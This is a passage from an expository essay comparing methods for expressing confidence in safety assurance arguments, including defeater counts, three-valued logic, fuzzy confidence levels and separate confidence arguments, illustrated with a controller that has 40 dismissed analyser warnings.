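Bloomfield and Rushby consider both theories a poor fit for their method. In their view, people who apply them to a whole argument try to judge three things at once: whether the logic holds, whether the objections have been answered, and how strong the argument is. Assurance 2.0 takes these in turn, so only a positive argument remains by the time anyone calculates confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also think the many competing combination rules suggest that researchers have not settled how to apply Dempster-Shafer theory.

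This is a good reason not to use disbelief to repair an argument that still has open objections. It is less convincing for residual concerns, which are the only part of a finished argument that is not positive. The team has accepted that one of the 40 warnings may be real, and records of past mistakes are evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves find these theories plausible for weighing evidence against a claim.

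A team can therefore combine the two approaches by recording the concern as an opinion, converting it to 0.963, and carrying only that number up the argument. The opinion stays in the file, where the next assessor can use it to decide whether to look for more data or for better reviewers. For most concerns, a number with a range and a note of how many cases it is based on would be enough.

### Counting the doubts that people have removed

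Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, base their measure of confidence on Francis Bacon's principle that people become more justified in believing a claim as they identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. If a team has identified n of these reasons, called defeaters, and eliminated i, its confidence is stated as "i out of n" rather than as a probability. The approach later became known as eliminative argumentation.

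Their example is a program with four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error that would show up every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which eliminates three of the four defeaters against the claim. A proof eliminates the only defeater against the inference. Three defeaters against the evidence remain, such as that the results may belong to another version of the program. Confidence is therefore 4/8. This does not mean 50%, and it must not be reduced to 1/2, because that would suggest that only one doubt remains instead of four.

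They prefer the count because a probability can hide how little anyone has checked. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of them before any testing. The test raises this probability only to 99.9%, but it raises the count from 0/4 to 3/4.

For the controller, a team might list one defeater for each of the 40 warnings and a 41st for the possibility that the reviewer misread the analyser. If the reviewer's reasons count as eliminating the first 40, confidence is 40/41. Yet the remaining defeater accounts for almost half of the 3.7% doubt.

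The count is even more misleading when the doubts differ in importance. In the earlier variant of the example, the five warnings in code that runs constantly add more doubt than the other 35 combined. Suppose only a second engineer's check counts as elimination.

| Warnings that the second engineer clears | Count | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 35 less risky ones | 35/40 | 2.5% |
| The five riskier ones | 5/40 | 1.75% |

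The second choice leaves less doubt but has a far lower count. Goodenough and colleagues recognised that defeaters differ in likelihood and importance, but left accounting for those differences to later work. Weighting each defeater would help, but the team would then have to estimate the probabilities that the count was meant to avoid.

They also warn against comparing counts between arguments. Dividing the program into its two possible paths instead of its four blocks changes the result of the same test from 3/4 to 1/2. Similarly, recording the 40 warnings as one concern would reduce the count from 40 to 1.

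The approach leaves little room for a concern that a team knowingly accepts. According to Goodenough and colleagues, a team that cannot eliminate a defeater must either fix the system or change the claim. The controller's team could claim that the code raises no exceptions "except possibly at the 40 places", but step 3 would then have to show that the machine is safe if an exception occurs at one of them. This might be the better argument, given the separate circuit.

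A count is most useful during the work, as a list of what remains to be done. It should not be the basis for deciding whether to release the controller.

### Rating the strength of knowledge

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that nobody can tell from a number how well founded it is, and that this information disappears once the number enters a calculation. In their proposal, presented at the ESREL safety conference, each claim is "true", "false" or "uncertain". An assessor may choose "true" or "false" only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires four things:

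- The evidence is extensive, representative and consistent, and people have looked for evidence against it.
- Its interpretation is clear and uncontroversial.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or someone independent has verified it.
- The methods behind it are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

The concern about the 40 warnings fails the second test, because the verdict on 20 of them depends on what "may be zero" means. The assessor must then ask whether the team can control the matter, either by enforcing the claim or by detecting and responding to its failure. The circuit that cuts power to the motors might provide this control for the claim that the controller is safe. It would not help with the claim that the code raises no exceptions, which would remain "uncertain".

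The parent claim then becomes uncertain too, as does every claim above it. Hafver and colleagues would not accept an argument in that state. Under their rule, a false sideclaim makes its parent claim uncertain, not false. But if even one of the 40 warnings had an impact, the parent would be false, so the team should enter "none of the 40 warnings has an impact" as a subclaim.

This method directs attention to the ambiguous manual, which the team can address. But a 3.7% doubt and a 40% doubt receive the same label, so a team cannot use the method to compare concerns or decide whether one is small enough to accept. Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their rule into a probability, where 0.5 means complete ignorance, but advise against doing so because the result would look too precise. They have not yet tested the method on real cases. It seems best suited to an early review, or to concerns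 for which any percentage would be a guess.

### Confidence in words

Certus, the language in which assessors write their own rules for combining confidence, lets them express confidence in words that can still be used in calculations. Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range that can include some values only partly. "High" fully includes confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes values between 0.5 and 0.6 and between 0.8 and 0.9. The other built-in levels are "zero", "very low", "low", "medium", "very high" and "certain", where "certain" means exactly 1.

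A defeater also has a confidence level. For the controller, the assessor might have "very low" confidence that one of the 40 warnings will cause an exception. A rule could then keep the claim "no runtime exceptions" at the level of the analyser's evidence if the concern is "very low" or less, and otherwise drop it to "low". Diemert and Weber's example of a car's cruise control includes a rule that inspecting source code can never justify more than "high" confidence by itself. A similar limit would make sense for dismissed warnings. Managers can read and dispute such rules more easily than a formula full of weights.

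But the built-in levels are too coarse for this concern. Since "high" ends at 0.9 and "certain" is exactly 1, everything in between has to be "very high", whether the doubt is 3.7% or 8.7%. Users can define their own level, such as "within the limit" for 0.95 and above, but then they need numbers again.

They should also write their own rule for the concern, because the built-in rule for merging several items averages them. It scores the levels from 0 to 6 and counts defeaters as negative. As Diemert and Weber describe it, "very high" evidence with a "very low" defeater scores (5 − 1) / 2 = 2, which is only "low". Certus is still a prototype, and nobody has shown that its results are reliable enough for decisions. Its approach is attractive when experts can explain how one judgment should limit another but resist giving percentages.

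### A separate argument about confidence

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues published the method closest to the written justification for a number. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, they divide the case for a system into two arguments. The safety argument deals only with hazards and how the system controls them. The confidence argument explains why people should believe the safety argument. They call any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence an assurance deficit.

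The confidence argument has to show that there are good grounds for each inference, that the team has identified the deficits, and that the remaining ones are acceptable. A remaining deficit is acceptable if evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or if such evidence would barely weaken the safety argument.

One of their examples is an insulin pump whose design document might contain errors introduced by the word processor. They accept this deficit because nobody has reported such errors and because testing the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document. The second reason is much stronger, since users might never notice a corrupted figure.

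For the controller, the deficit is that nobody has proved the 40 warnings false. The team could cite the 600 rechecked dismissals to argue that a more powerful analyser would probably find no real fault among the 40 warnings. The team could also argue that the circuit would stop the motors if there were a real fault. A single number for the warnings leaves out this second argument, which matters more for safety.

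Hawkins and colleagues also want the overall confidence argument to examine whether several lines of argument share a deficit, as they would if the same reviewer had checked both the main program and the circuit. Numbers are optional in their approach, for people who find them useful.

The second argument can become as large as the first. For large systems, Hawkins and colleagues accept that a team may have to cover only the most important claims. It is also hard to know when a deficit is acceptable. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli found little guidance on this and pointed out that a regulator would have to judge whether one qualitative argument gives enough confidence in another.

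A confidence argument is a good choice when the reasons for accepting a concern are more persuasive than any number, or when a regulator distrusts numbers. At a minimum, a developer can say which parts of its argument it considers weakest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask for this if they cannot get an assessment of confidence.

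### Whether other methods have residual concerns

Bloomfield and Rushby state that none of the other methods they compare have residual concerns in their arguments. The idea itself is older. A remaining assurance deficit, as Hawkins and colleagues use the term, is a known gap that a team has examined and decided to accept, which is almost exactly what a residual concern is. Bloomfield and Rushby's statement still holds because it covers methods for calculating confidence, and Hawkins and colleagues calculate nothing.

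Denney and colleagues' method, which is part of the comparison, turns a safety argument into a Bayesian network to measure what the confidence argument leaves to judgment. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves report that the network includes a variable called "assurance deficits acceptable". It depends on two other variables, which represent whether the argument is sufficient and whether its context is appropriate. A team using this method therefore puts a number on the doubts it has accepted.

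The statement is true only because of the words "in their arguments". The variable is part of the network and doesn't correspond to any particular claim or concern. Someone who lowered it because of the 40 warnings would leave no record of the reason, and could not tell from the result whether rechecking five dismissals would help. The scale is also coarse, since "very high" covers everything from 0.8 to 1. The network calculates most of its values as weighted averages, which can hide a single bad value, as Graydon and Holloway's examples showed.

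Cyra and Górski's method, also in the comparison, is at least as close. Bloomfield and Rushby report that it uses Dempster-Shafer theory, allows counterevidence in a finished argument, and allows a step to have a gap that none of its subclaims covers. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that a residual concern may itself stand for a missing subclaim, so such a gap looks very much like a residual concern.

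Their claim to originality is therefore narrower than it sounds, because others had already recorded accepted doubts, measured them as a group and left visible gaps in their arguments. The new method adds a separate entry for each accepted concern, attached to the step it threatens, with a probability that a reader can challenge.
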